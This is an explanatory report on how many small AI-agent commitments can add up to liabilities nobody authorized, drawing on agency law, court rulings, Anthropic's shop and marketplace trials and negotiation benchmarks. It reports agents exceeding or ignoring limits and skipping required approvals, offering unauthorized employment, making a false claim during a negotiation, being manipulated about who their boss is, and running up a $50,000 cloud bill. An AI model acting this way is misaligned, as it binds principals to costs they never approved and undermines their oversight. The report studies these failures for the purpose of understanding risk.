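# How small commitments made by AI agents could add up to large liabilities that nobody authorized

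## What is an agent-made commitment, and in what ways can it be unauthorized?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that can take actions as well as produce text. People and firms have begun to let agents buy, negotiate and sign on their behalf. Whoever sets up an agent usually approves rules, such as a budget, a list of suppliers or a ceiling on any one order, rather than individual deals. That person may approve every rule the agent follows and still never approve the total it commits them to. The question is whether many small commitments could add up to a liability that is large, falls due all at once, or goes unnoticed. This is partly a matter of law and partly one of accounting and control, and banks and trading firms faced versions of it long before AI agents existed.

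Some firms already let agents buy and negotiate on their own. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies can give agents a budget and a set of rules, and the agents then choose and buy software from Amazon's store without further help. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press article, describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals while their owners are still working out how much authority software should have. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, a consumer product that appeared in November 2026, can pay merchants, but a person must approve each purchase. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026), an opinion piece, predicts that this safeguard will not last, because an agent that asks about every purchase only makes checkout faster. Without the safeguard,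 the user would approve an instruction once and the agent would decide the rest.

### Parties, obligations and exposure

Most of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency, which developed around human agents. The principal is the person or organization for whom an agent acts, and the counterparty is the other party to the deal. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives two everyday examples of agents: a real estate agent who negotiates for a house buyer, and a bar manager who orders supplies in the bar's name because running the menu is part of the job. The paper uses the term "Transactional Agents" for AI systems that make monetary or contractual commitments. Unlike the bar manager, such a system is not a legal person, so it cannot itself owe anything. If its deal binds anyone, it binds a person or a firm, and the courts decide when that happens. Technical permission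 does not settle whether anyone is bound. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had access and permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the act.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the case for delegating authority to agents on the grounds that an agent that can only make suggestions leaves the work to its user. Giving an agent more powers therefore makes it more useful, but also increases the risk.

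A commitment is any act that obliges the principal to pay or deliver something, or to do or refrain from doing something, now or later. Some commitments create a contingent obligation, which falls due only if a certain event occurs. Suppose a retailer's agent sells 10,000 heaters and promises each buyer a refund of the difference if the price drops within ninety days. On the day of the sales, the retailer owes nothing under that promise. If it cuts the price by $30 during the ninety days, it owes up to $300,000. Exposure is the amount a party could have to pay or could lose under its open commitments, so the retailer's exposure includes that potential $300,000 even before it cuts the price.

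Exposure can be measured gross or net. If one agent agrees to buy timber for $100,000 and another agent of the same firm agrees to sell $90,000 worth of it at the same price, the firm's gross exposure is the sum of the two commitments, $190,000. Its net exposure is the difference between them, $10,000. The net figure describes the firm's position well as long as the supplier and the customer both honor their agreements. If the customer goes bankrupt, the firm still owes its supplier $100,000 and is left with the unsold timber.

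The face value of a deal also does not always show how much a firm could lose. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, points out that a canceled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses after the firm has canceled, returned or recovered what it can. A control that treats all three the same will either fail to catch the dangerous contract or block the harmless draft order.

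### Commitments that involve no payment at first

Payments are the most visible commitments an agent can make. The table lists the common kinds of commitment and when each would normally appear in the principal's records.

| Commitment | What the principal owes | First sign of the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Payment for the goods | The order itself, then an invoice |
| Renewing subscription | A fee each period until someone cancels | The first charge |
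| Price guarantee | A refund or lower price if prices fall | The sale, if the record includes the guarantee |
| Delivery promise | Goods or work by a date, often with a penalty | A claim after a missed date |
| Exclusivity | A duty not to deal with rivals | A complaint after a deal with a rival |
| Indemnity | Compensation for certain losses of the counterparty | A demand for payment |
| Accepted terms of service | Whatever the terms contain | A charge or a dispute |

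Delivery promises, exclusivity agreements, indemnities and accepted terms may not appear in the accounts until something goes wrong. Accounts departments work mainly from invoices and payments, and an agent can make these commitments without producing either. The wording exists somewhere, perhaps in an email thread, in the agent's log or on the counterparty's website, but nobody has recorded it as an amount owed, and often nobody could say what the amount should be.

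Exclusivity is probably the least intuitive of them. A purchasing agent might win a discount on packaging by promising that the firm will buy from a single supplier for two years. The promise costs nothing until a second agent, with no record of it, orders boxes from a rival. Even if that order is small and within budget, it puts the firm in breach of contract. An indemnity is more like an insurance policy for which the firm collects no premium, so even a hundred of them cost nothing until someone makes a claim.

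People already accept terms without reading them. *Demo* (2025), a paper on a browser tool that explains terms of service, cites research in which 86% of users spent less than a minute on the terms and 93% accepted them although they contained deliberately unreasonable clauses. Automatic renewal is among the terms that people accept this way. An agent that clicks "accept" may therefore do no worse than its principal would have, but it can click far more often. The documents can also be important ones. The test tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) include a lease, an intellectual-property agreement and an exclusive talent-management contract, and an agent fails if it types the user's name into the signature block without reviewing the terms or warning the user. These tasks are constructed traps, but they show that an agent told to finish some paperwork could bind its user just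 by filling in a signature block.

### Four ways in which authority can be missing

"Unauthorized" suggests that an agent broke a rule. That is only one possibility, and each of the following cases puts a different demand on any control meant to prevent it:

1. One commitment exceeds its limit.
2. Every commitment is within its limit, but the total is not.
3. The principal approved the price but not the other terms.
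4. The authority was mistaken, withdrawn or out of date.

A single oversized order is the easiest case to catch, because the check only has to compare the order's amount with a fixed limit. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a rule-checking step for agents, describes a hypothetical procurement agent about to place a $45,000 order in a workflow with a $10,000 threshold. The agent suspends the order and refers it to the supply chain manager, who approves it. This kind of per-action limit, a ceiling on any single commitment, would not have caught five orders of $9,000, which also total $45,000.

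Mohammadi's main example has this second form, and no agent in it splits an order or misbehaves. Fifty procurement agents each manage one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The firm tolerates $250,000 of unhedged exposure over a trading day. When a supplier's prices jump, it makes sense for each agent to buy immediately, and they all do. If all fifty ordered up to their caps, they would commit $2.5 million without any reviewer seeing that total. Mohammadi simulated a version of this fleet with more typical order sizes and allowed for the value the firm could recover afterwards. Every purchase passed its per-order check, yet exposure exceeded the firm's tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the tolerance on average. The frequency means little because the simulation assumes the shared trigger and the firm's tolerance, but the result does show that checking each order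 correctly does not limit the total.

If a firm has written down a tolerance of $250,000, then $2.5 million in commitments is unauthorized, even if the firm allowed each of its fifty agents to commit $50,000. The tolerance is an aggregate limit, a ceiling on the total of all open commitments, and the agents have exceeded it. The case is harder to judge if the firm never set such a limit. No one prohibited the total, so "unauthorized" can only mean that no one with the power to decide ever considered it, which is a weaker complaint than disobedience. This may be the more common situation, and from outside it looks like fifty properly approved orders.

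In Wagman's story of a family holiday, the user approves a price but not the terms. The user sets a budget of $5,000, and the agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach. It then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that agents' permissions still center on price, timing and product, so they don't naturally accommodate an instruction such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." The family loses a holiday at worst, but the same gap could let an agent commit a firm to a $500-a-month service contract with an unlimited indemnity on its ninth page. A spending limit would not catch the indemnity, because it checks only the price. Any commitment that involves no payment at first can get through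 in the same way.

In the last case, the agent's authority is reduced while it is negotiating. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical company that authorizes a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the principal realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. Because the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

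That case involves two faults. First, the $20,000 limit was a mistake from the start, so if the agent had closed the deal on the first day, it would have obeyed its limit and still spent more than anyone intended. Second, the correction did not reach the agent, which did not check its authority again before closing. Another check would have stopped the deal, but only because the principal had noticed the mistake by then. The agent passed the one check it made because that check used the wrong limit, so a control that catches an ordinary oversized order can miss this case. Reid and colleagues add that two agents may differ over what a phrase such as "place order" commits them to, so each principal could sincerely deny having agreed to the other's version.

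*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often AI agents act on an old limit. In the study, 17 models negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and sales for simulated principals, some of whom tightened their limit at the third turn. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 13% satisfied only the old limit. A simple rule-based program with the same information never exceeded the limit, so the models had the information they needed to comply. Checking again would have been enough in the Gradient Institute's example, but Liu's results show that a model can have the current limit and still settle on the old one. Agents also skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu tested only models with downloadable weights, none of them very large and most with extended reasoning switched off, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest agents now in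 use.

### One large loss, many similar losses, and losses that spread

Whether a liability was authorized is a separate question from how far its damage reaches. One principal may suffer a large loss, many principals may suffer similar losses, or a loss may spread from one firm to another. Only the last two are systemic. Kaufman and Scott (2003) acknowledge in *What Is Systemic Risk* that writers use the term in several senses, but they define it as the risk of breakdown in an entire system as opposed to its individual parts. By that definition, the loss is not systemic if a firm's agents bankrupt only that firm.

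Many principals suffer similar losses only if there is a common shock, meaning one cause that affects many agents or firms at once. If thousands of firms used agents built on the same model, and that model misread a standard renewal clause, each firm could face the same unwanted contract without owing anything to the others. (This example is conjecture.) Scale still matters, since a million people who each pay $10 for an unwanted subscription share a cause, but their losses don't bring down a system. A shock can also affect many agents that belong to one principal. Mohammadi's fifty agents all respond to a single price alert, but they all act for one firm, so the result is a large loss for that firm alone. The word "fleet" is ambiguous here because it may mean all the agents of one principal or all the agents built on one model.

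Losses spread only between firms that are linked. Kaufman and Scott quote a governor of the Bank of England who compared firms with mutual debts to roped mountaineers, who all fall if one does. But if firm A fails to pay firm B, B fails only if its loss is greater than its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. The same is true of any firm that B then fails to pay, so a firm with enough capital stops the chain. When the American bank Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected all its creditors. Congressional staff later calculated that without this protection, and with a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, 27 of those banks would have become insolvent.

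In a study of Canadian banks, central-bank researchers Halaj and Hipp (2024) separate contagion, which spreads through direct exposures, forced sales and market sentiment, from common exposures, which arise because banks hold overlapping portfolios. But one can set off the other. Kaufman and Scott describe how, after a first failure, creditors look for firms with similar risks and withdraw their money before they know which of those firms are sound.

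## When is a principal bound by what its AI agent agreed?

Small commitments can add up to a large liability only if they bind the principal. A human agent's commitments can do so under the doctrines of actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

Suppose a bar owner tells his manager to keep the cellar stocked and lets her spend up to $2,000 per order. When she orders $1,500 of wine, the owner must pay because he gave her the power to place that order, which is called actual authority. It also covers details he never mentioned, such as the choice of delivery firm. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent has implied authority to do what she reasonably understands the task to require.

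Later the owner cuts her limit to $500 without telling the wine merchant, and she places another $1,500 order. She no longer has actual authority, but the merchant has filled many such orders with the owner's approval and has no reason to doubt this one. She therefore has apparent authority, and the owner must pay for this order too. Then she leases a van in the bar's name, which bar managers don't normally do. The owner could refuse the lease, but if he learns its terms and keeps the van, he ratifies the lease and is bound as though he had approved it in advance.

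Courts apply these doctrines to one deal at a time. The suppliers that dealt with Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents had no reason to know how large a total the firm would accept, so under ordinary agency principles each order would bind the firm. The firm would have a better chance of escaping a single absurdly large order, because its size might have given the supplier reason to doubt the agent's authority.

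Ratification could add to a firm's total liability. It normally requires the principal to know the important facts, so a firm has arguably not ratified a contract if its accounts software pays the first invoice before anyone has read the terms. But a manager who knows the terms, sees the charge every month and does nothing to stop it has probably ratified the contract.

### Why software does not fit neatly

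Agency requires both sides to consent. As Riedl and Desai point out, a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty, and can face financial or even criminal penalties for misconduct. In one of their examples, an agent authorized to spend $100 on a courier spends $150 and has to cover the extra $50. Software cannot consent or be sued, so the principal must cover the $50 unless they can recover it from the counterparty or the software's supplier.

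Apparent authority is also harder to judge for AI agents. A wine merchant knows roughly what bar managers do, which helps determine how much authority the merchant may reasonably believe a manager has. No comparable custom exists for a purchasing agent built on a language model. Its owner may have given it a budget of $500 or $5 million, and the seller may also be software.

It can even be unclear whom the agent serves. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. One option is to treat the company behind the software as the agent, since a company can consent and be sued. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California considered a claim that the vendor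 of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The court let the claim proceed but did not decide whether it was true, and the case was about hiring.

### The statutes on automated contracts

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute for American states, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". This wording is from the Massachusetts version, published by the Massachusetts General Court as *Automated transactions; contracts*. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. According to the drafters' official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. A principal therefore cannot escape a contract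 merely because nobody reviewed it. Other defenses, including mistake, remain available because section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

The error rule in section 10 protects only a human who makes a mistake in dealing with somebody else's machine. If a person types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a seller's automated system, and the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, the buyer can undo the order. The buyer must notify the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. The drafters' comments treat an error by the machine itself as a system error, which falls under the law of mistake or any error-checking procedure the parties had agreed on. If the buyer's own AI agent makes the same mistake, the buyer apparently doesn't get the protection that a person typing the order would have had.

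The most recent international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade-law commission adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, it attributes each action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. The guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It also explains that article 7 identifies the person behind an action, but other law determines what that person owes. The law of agency continues to apply.

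Under article 8, which countries may leave out, the counterparty cannot rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew or should have known that the principal did not expect it. The rule can apply to a single term as well as to a whole contract. In the earlier example of an unlimited indemnity in a cheap service contract, the principal has a good argument under article 8 if the supplier included the clause to catch automated buyers. If the clause is common in that trade and the supplier saw nothing unusual in it, the principal probably does not have a good argument.

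### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on what a company owes for its chatbot's statements. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking flights between Vancouver and Toronto, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

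Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

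The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a careless false statement. Riedl and Desai describe the chatbot as having authorized a lower fare, but the tribunal did not find that it had made a contract or had authority to make one. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an agent's agreement binds its owner. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Another company might do better if it put a clear disclaimer in evidence. The decision also does not bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

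### *Quoine v. B2C2*

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned contracts made by software on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was the main trader supplying it with offers. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and the market ran short of offers. The exchange's software then wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

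The offers it found came from B2C2, another trading firm. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for use when market data was too sparse. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times that rate, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

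Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's main defense, that the contracts rested on a mistake. The majority found no mistake about the terms, because both sides' programs had done what they were programmed to do. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the majority treated this as a mistake about the circumstances of the trades. Even if that kind of mistake had counted, Quoine would have had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. Since no human was present when the programs traded, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contracts were made. He had set the price mainly to protect his firm from unexpected events and had no plan to exploit other people's errors. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had breached them by canceling the trades.

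Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He found the answer obvious, because B2C2's own email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since this would have harmed no third party.

The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models generally do not, and nobody writes down in advance the terms they will accept. A court looking for the programmer's knowledge would have to choose among the model's developer, the firm that deployed the agent and the employee who wrote its instructions. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for Singapore's law of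 mistake. Mance's test would be easier to apply to these agents, because it does not depend on what anyone knew when the software was written.

One customer supposedly paid with bitcoin, most of which was not in its account. Mance doubted whether Quoine could have had even apparent authority to commit the customer to that payment, though the parties had not argued the point. The case left the question unanswered, and it would also arise for firms whose agents commit them to more than they can pay.

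### Three ways to allocate the loss

The rules and rulings so far suggest three positions. Courts could attribute everything an agent does to whoever deployed it. They could apply agency law by analogy, making the principal liable only for what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do. Or they could attribute the agent's actions to the principal by default but not hold the principal to obvious mistakes, as Mance and article 8 would.

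A more radical objection is that there may be no contract at all. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, an article by an Australian law firm, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Scholz's argument is hard to reconcile with section 14, at least as its drafters explained it. It would also reward carelessness by giving the best defense to the principal with the vaguest instructions.

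The three positions differ less in practice when the loss is spread over many small deals. Suppose a firm's agent makes 1,000 bad deals with 1,000 suppliers and loses $300 on each, or $300,000 in all. If contesting a deal costs $500 in staff time that the firm cannot recover, the firm loses more by contesting it than by accepting it, even if it wins. These figures are invented, but *Moffatt* suggests they are plausible. That dispute was worth C$650.88 and went to a tribunal designed to be quick and cheap, yet the decision came fifteen months after the first booking. Moffatt got the C$125 fee back and used no lawyer, but a firm would have to pay someone to do that work for each deal it contested.

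If the law attributes everything to the deployer, the firm bears the whole $300,000. Counterparties can then deal with agents without investigating them, and the party that chose and configured the agent has a reason to control it. But a supplier who deliberately tricks agents may keep the proceeds. Blycha and colleagues discuss a related proposal, strict liability for the harm that agents cause, and warn that it could deter firms from using agents if the firms cannot practically manage or insure the exposure.

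Agency law, applied by analogy, gives the firm a defense against suppliers who knew that the agent was exceeding its authority. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 suppliers knew. The firm could in principle avoid $90,000 of the loss, but contesting those deals would cost $150,000, and the other 700 deals would still bind it. If every deal was within the agent's limits, the firm is bound by all 1,000.

A legal escape for obvious mistakes helps least when the build-up of losses is hardest to see. *Quoine* involved a few trades at an absurd price. A supplier may not recognize the firm's $300 loss on an ordinary order as a mistake. The total would alarm the firm, but no supplier knows it. Even if each of 1,000 deals were absurd on its face and the firm had a good legal argument against every one, it would spend $500 to recover $300 each time.

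In practice, who bears the loss depends largely on who is holding the money. If the firm has already paid, it must pursue the suppliers, and it will usually give up. If it has not paid, each supplier must decide whether to pursue $300, and many will give up even if the law is on their side. The loss is then spread across 1,000 suppliers. Automatic card payments favor the supplier. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026), Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, explains that banks treat a purchase by an authorized agent as the customer's responsibility. According to the article, American Express is the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect AI purchases.

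The firm might instead try to recover from the company that built the agent. A single claim for $300,000 is worth bringing, and the Model Law leaves such claims open, although the developer's terms of service may limit them. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable legal claims if they cause harm while acting for users, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also described uncertainty about liability, contractual protections and responsibility for what the agents do. The reported warning doesn't address whether an agent's deal binds the user, who could owe a supplier money whether or not Anthropic owed the user compensation. It is also weak evidence of how likely a claim is, because companies include such warnings routinely. Mowshowitz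 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes filings of this kind as mostly repetitive boilerplate.

Contesting small deals can become worthwhile if one procedure can settle many of them. A firm that made all 1,000 deals with one supplier would have a single $300,000 dispute, which is large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. An exchange or marketplace can also adopt rules for reversing erroneous trades, and article 8 would leave such rules in place. Quoine tried to cancel all thirteen trades at once but lost because its contract with users gave it no right to do so. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses for deals between businesses, drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them as of the May 2026 draft. Such clauses bind only the parties that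 accept them, so a firm with 1,000 separate suppliers would need each supplier's agreement before the agent made its deals.

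## What have AI agents already committed people and firms to?

The firm with 1,000 bad deals was hypothetical. There are far fewer documented cases, and the sums involved are modest. The cases are mainly office trials with real goods, simulated negotiations between models, and two cloud-computing bills far larger than anyone had planned.

### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of the Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius lost money in the first phase. In the second phase, it ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), had better research and stock-keeping tools, and reported to a second agent, Seymour Cash. One of Cash's rules was that it had to approve all financial decisions. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to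 go to a human before every purchase.

An employee asked the shop to set a price now for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Cash found a supplier charging $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260 in all. The employee would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the employee would pay the shop. At $1 a pound the shop would have owed $140, and the draft set no limit on what it could owe. Cash suggested using the same arrangement for other bulk goods. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts.

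The amount was trivial, but the restriction on payments would not have stopped the deal, because no payment was due until January. The human who handled purchases might have learned of the deal only when the employee asked for the money. A colleague who knew of an obscure law stopped it. The colleague's objection applied only to onions and did not address the shop's open-ended promise to cover a price rise.

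Claudius also tried to hire someone. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius backed down, adding that the CEO would have had to approve the job anyway.

That approval may have been easy to get. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused more than a hundred, which implies more than 800 approvals. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A store credit is a promise of goods later, so the shop gave away less at the time of sale but owed more afterwards. Anthropic concluded that the shop may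 have started making money in spite of its CEO, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Claudius could also be wrong about who its boss was. Anthropic held a vote on what to name the new CEO agent, and an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee named Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to step in. A rule that the CEO must approve every financial decision offers little protection if a customer can persuade the agent that someone else is CEO.

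These episodes show what someone could talk the agents into. They are weaker evidence of what would happen with ordinary customers, because many of the employees were trying to trick Claudius, and Anthropic had added no special defenses against this. With customers who acted in good faith, the shop improved a great deal, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. In the first phase, Claudius often promised low prices and fast delivery without checking either. Once its instructions required it to research both first, its prices rose and its delivery promises became more realistic.

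### A market with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second trial, run in December 2025, in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. 69 employees each received a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. For a week, their agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's internal chat system without going back to the employees for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

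One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but apparently did not know he had one. A firm could have the same problem if two of its agents each had good reason to order the same equipment.

Some deals involved no money. One employee's agent offered a free day with its owner's dog, and another employee's agent accepted after a long exchange in which one of the agents falsely claimed to have just moved into a new home. The two employees kept the appointment, and the false claim did no harm. A false claim like this could be more serious between strangers, since a chatbot's careless false statement made Air Canada liable in *Moffatt*.

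Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the agents negotiated over the same goods but nobody exchanged anything. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

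The participants did not notice, and on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

Small overpayments can also add up to a large loss without any single deal looking wrong, though overpaying is different from taking on an unauthorized obligation. If a firm overpaid by $2.45 on each of 100,000 purchases, it would lose $245,000. A manager who read a sample of the deals might rate them all as fair, as Anthropic's employees did.

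Of these trials, Project Deal most resembles a situation where small commitments might build up, because the agents made many deals with many people and nobody reviewed the deals. But the budgets were small, everyone worked for the same company, and the participants settled up soon afterwards. The market didn't run long enough for obligations to accumulate unnoticed.

### How often agents break their limits

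Simulated negotiations involve no real money, but researchers can run thousands of them and count the mistakes. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 real products from a set of vehicles, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and the buyer was told to reject any deal over budget. At the lowest budget, no acceptable deal existed, so the right choice was to walk away.

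| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below wholesale cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

The weakest models went over budget most often, but OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, still did so more often than four of the other models. No buyer exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so the overall rates depend heavily on how many impossible or very tight budgets the researchers included. A firm that gave its agents realistic budgets should see fewer violations.

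Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. A spending limit would not have caught this, because they stayed within their budgets. If a firm's purchasing agents behave the same way, raising the limit on each order could increase what the firm actually pays as well as the most it could pay.

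Judging whether a contract will make money is harder than judging whether a price is within a budget. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. Each unit cost the supplier $30, and the retailer could resell it for $60. Only the retailer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low. The agents bargained over quantity and total payment, and both had instructions to reject any contract on which they could expect to lose money.

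Liang and Xu divided nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into three tiers and had each model negotiate against a copy of itself. In 19.2% of cases, models in the lowest tier (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) accepted a contract that would lose money for one side. The middle tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B) did so in 0.6% of cases, and the top tier (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did.

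GPT-4o-mini had the lowest over-budget rate in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, at 0.36%, but 36.2% of its negotiations in Liang and Xu's experiment ended in a loss-making contract. The experiments differ in several ways, but the kind of calculation involved probably explains much of the gap. An agent can stay within a budget by comparing two numbers, whereas the retailer's agent had to estimate sales under uncertain demand to judge a supply contract. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the retailer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Price guarantees and indemnities require the same kind of estimate, so an agent's record of keeping to budgets is a poor guide to how well it would handle them.

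Almost all the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models tested that do not reason step by step before answering. This fits Liu's finding that models with extended reasoning mostly switched off often settled on outdated limits. But the two models were also the oldest tested, so the difference could be due to their age.

Even when Liang and Xu paired top-tier models from different companies, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss-making contract, each time with Qwen3-Max as the supplier. At that rate, a firm that closed 100,000 deals would have about 200 such contracts. Newer models have since replaced all three top-tier models, and the steep improvement from tier to tier is a reason to expect fewer mistakes from the newer ones.

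But better models would not necessarily prevent small commitments from adding up. In both experiments, each negotiation was separate, and no agent had to keep track of what it or other agents had already agreed to. A model could pass both tests perfectly and still contribute to a build-up like the one involving Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents, since each of them kept to its own limit.

### Two runaway bills

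The clearest real losses have come from cloud computing, where customers pay for each use of a service. Each paid request is a small commitment, and an agent can make thousands in an hour.

The largest of these cases comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security firm. Pogorelec (2026) covers it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed global financial-services company had an agent that investigated anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted entry, and when the tool it used to format the entry failed, the agent kept trying to correct the entry. With no attacker involved, it made over 15,000 paid requests in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

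The requests averaged a little over $3 each, so a $10 limit per request would have let a typical one through. This is a real example of small commitments adding up to a sum nobody approved. It involved only one agent and one supplier, and $50,000 is not much for a global financial company.

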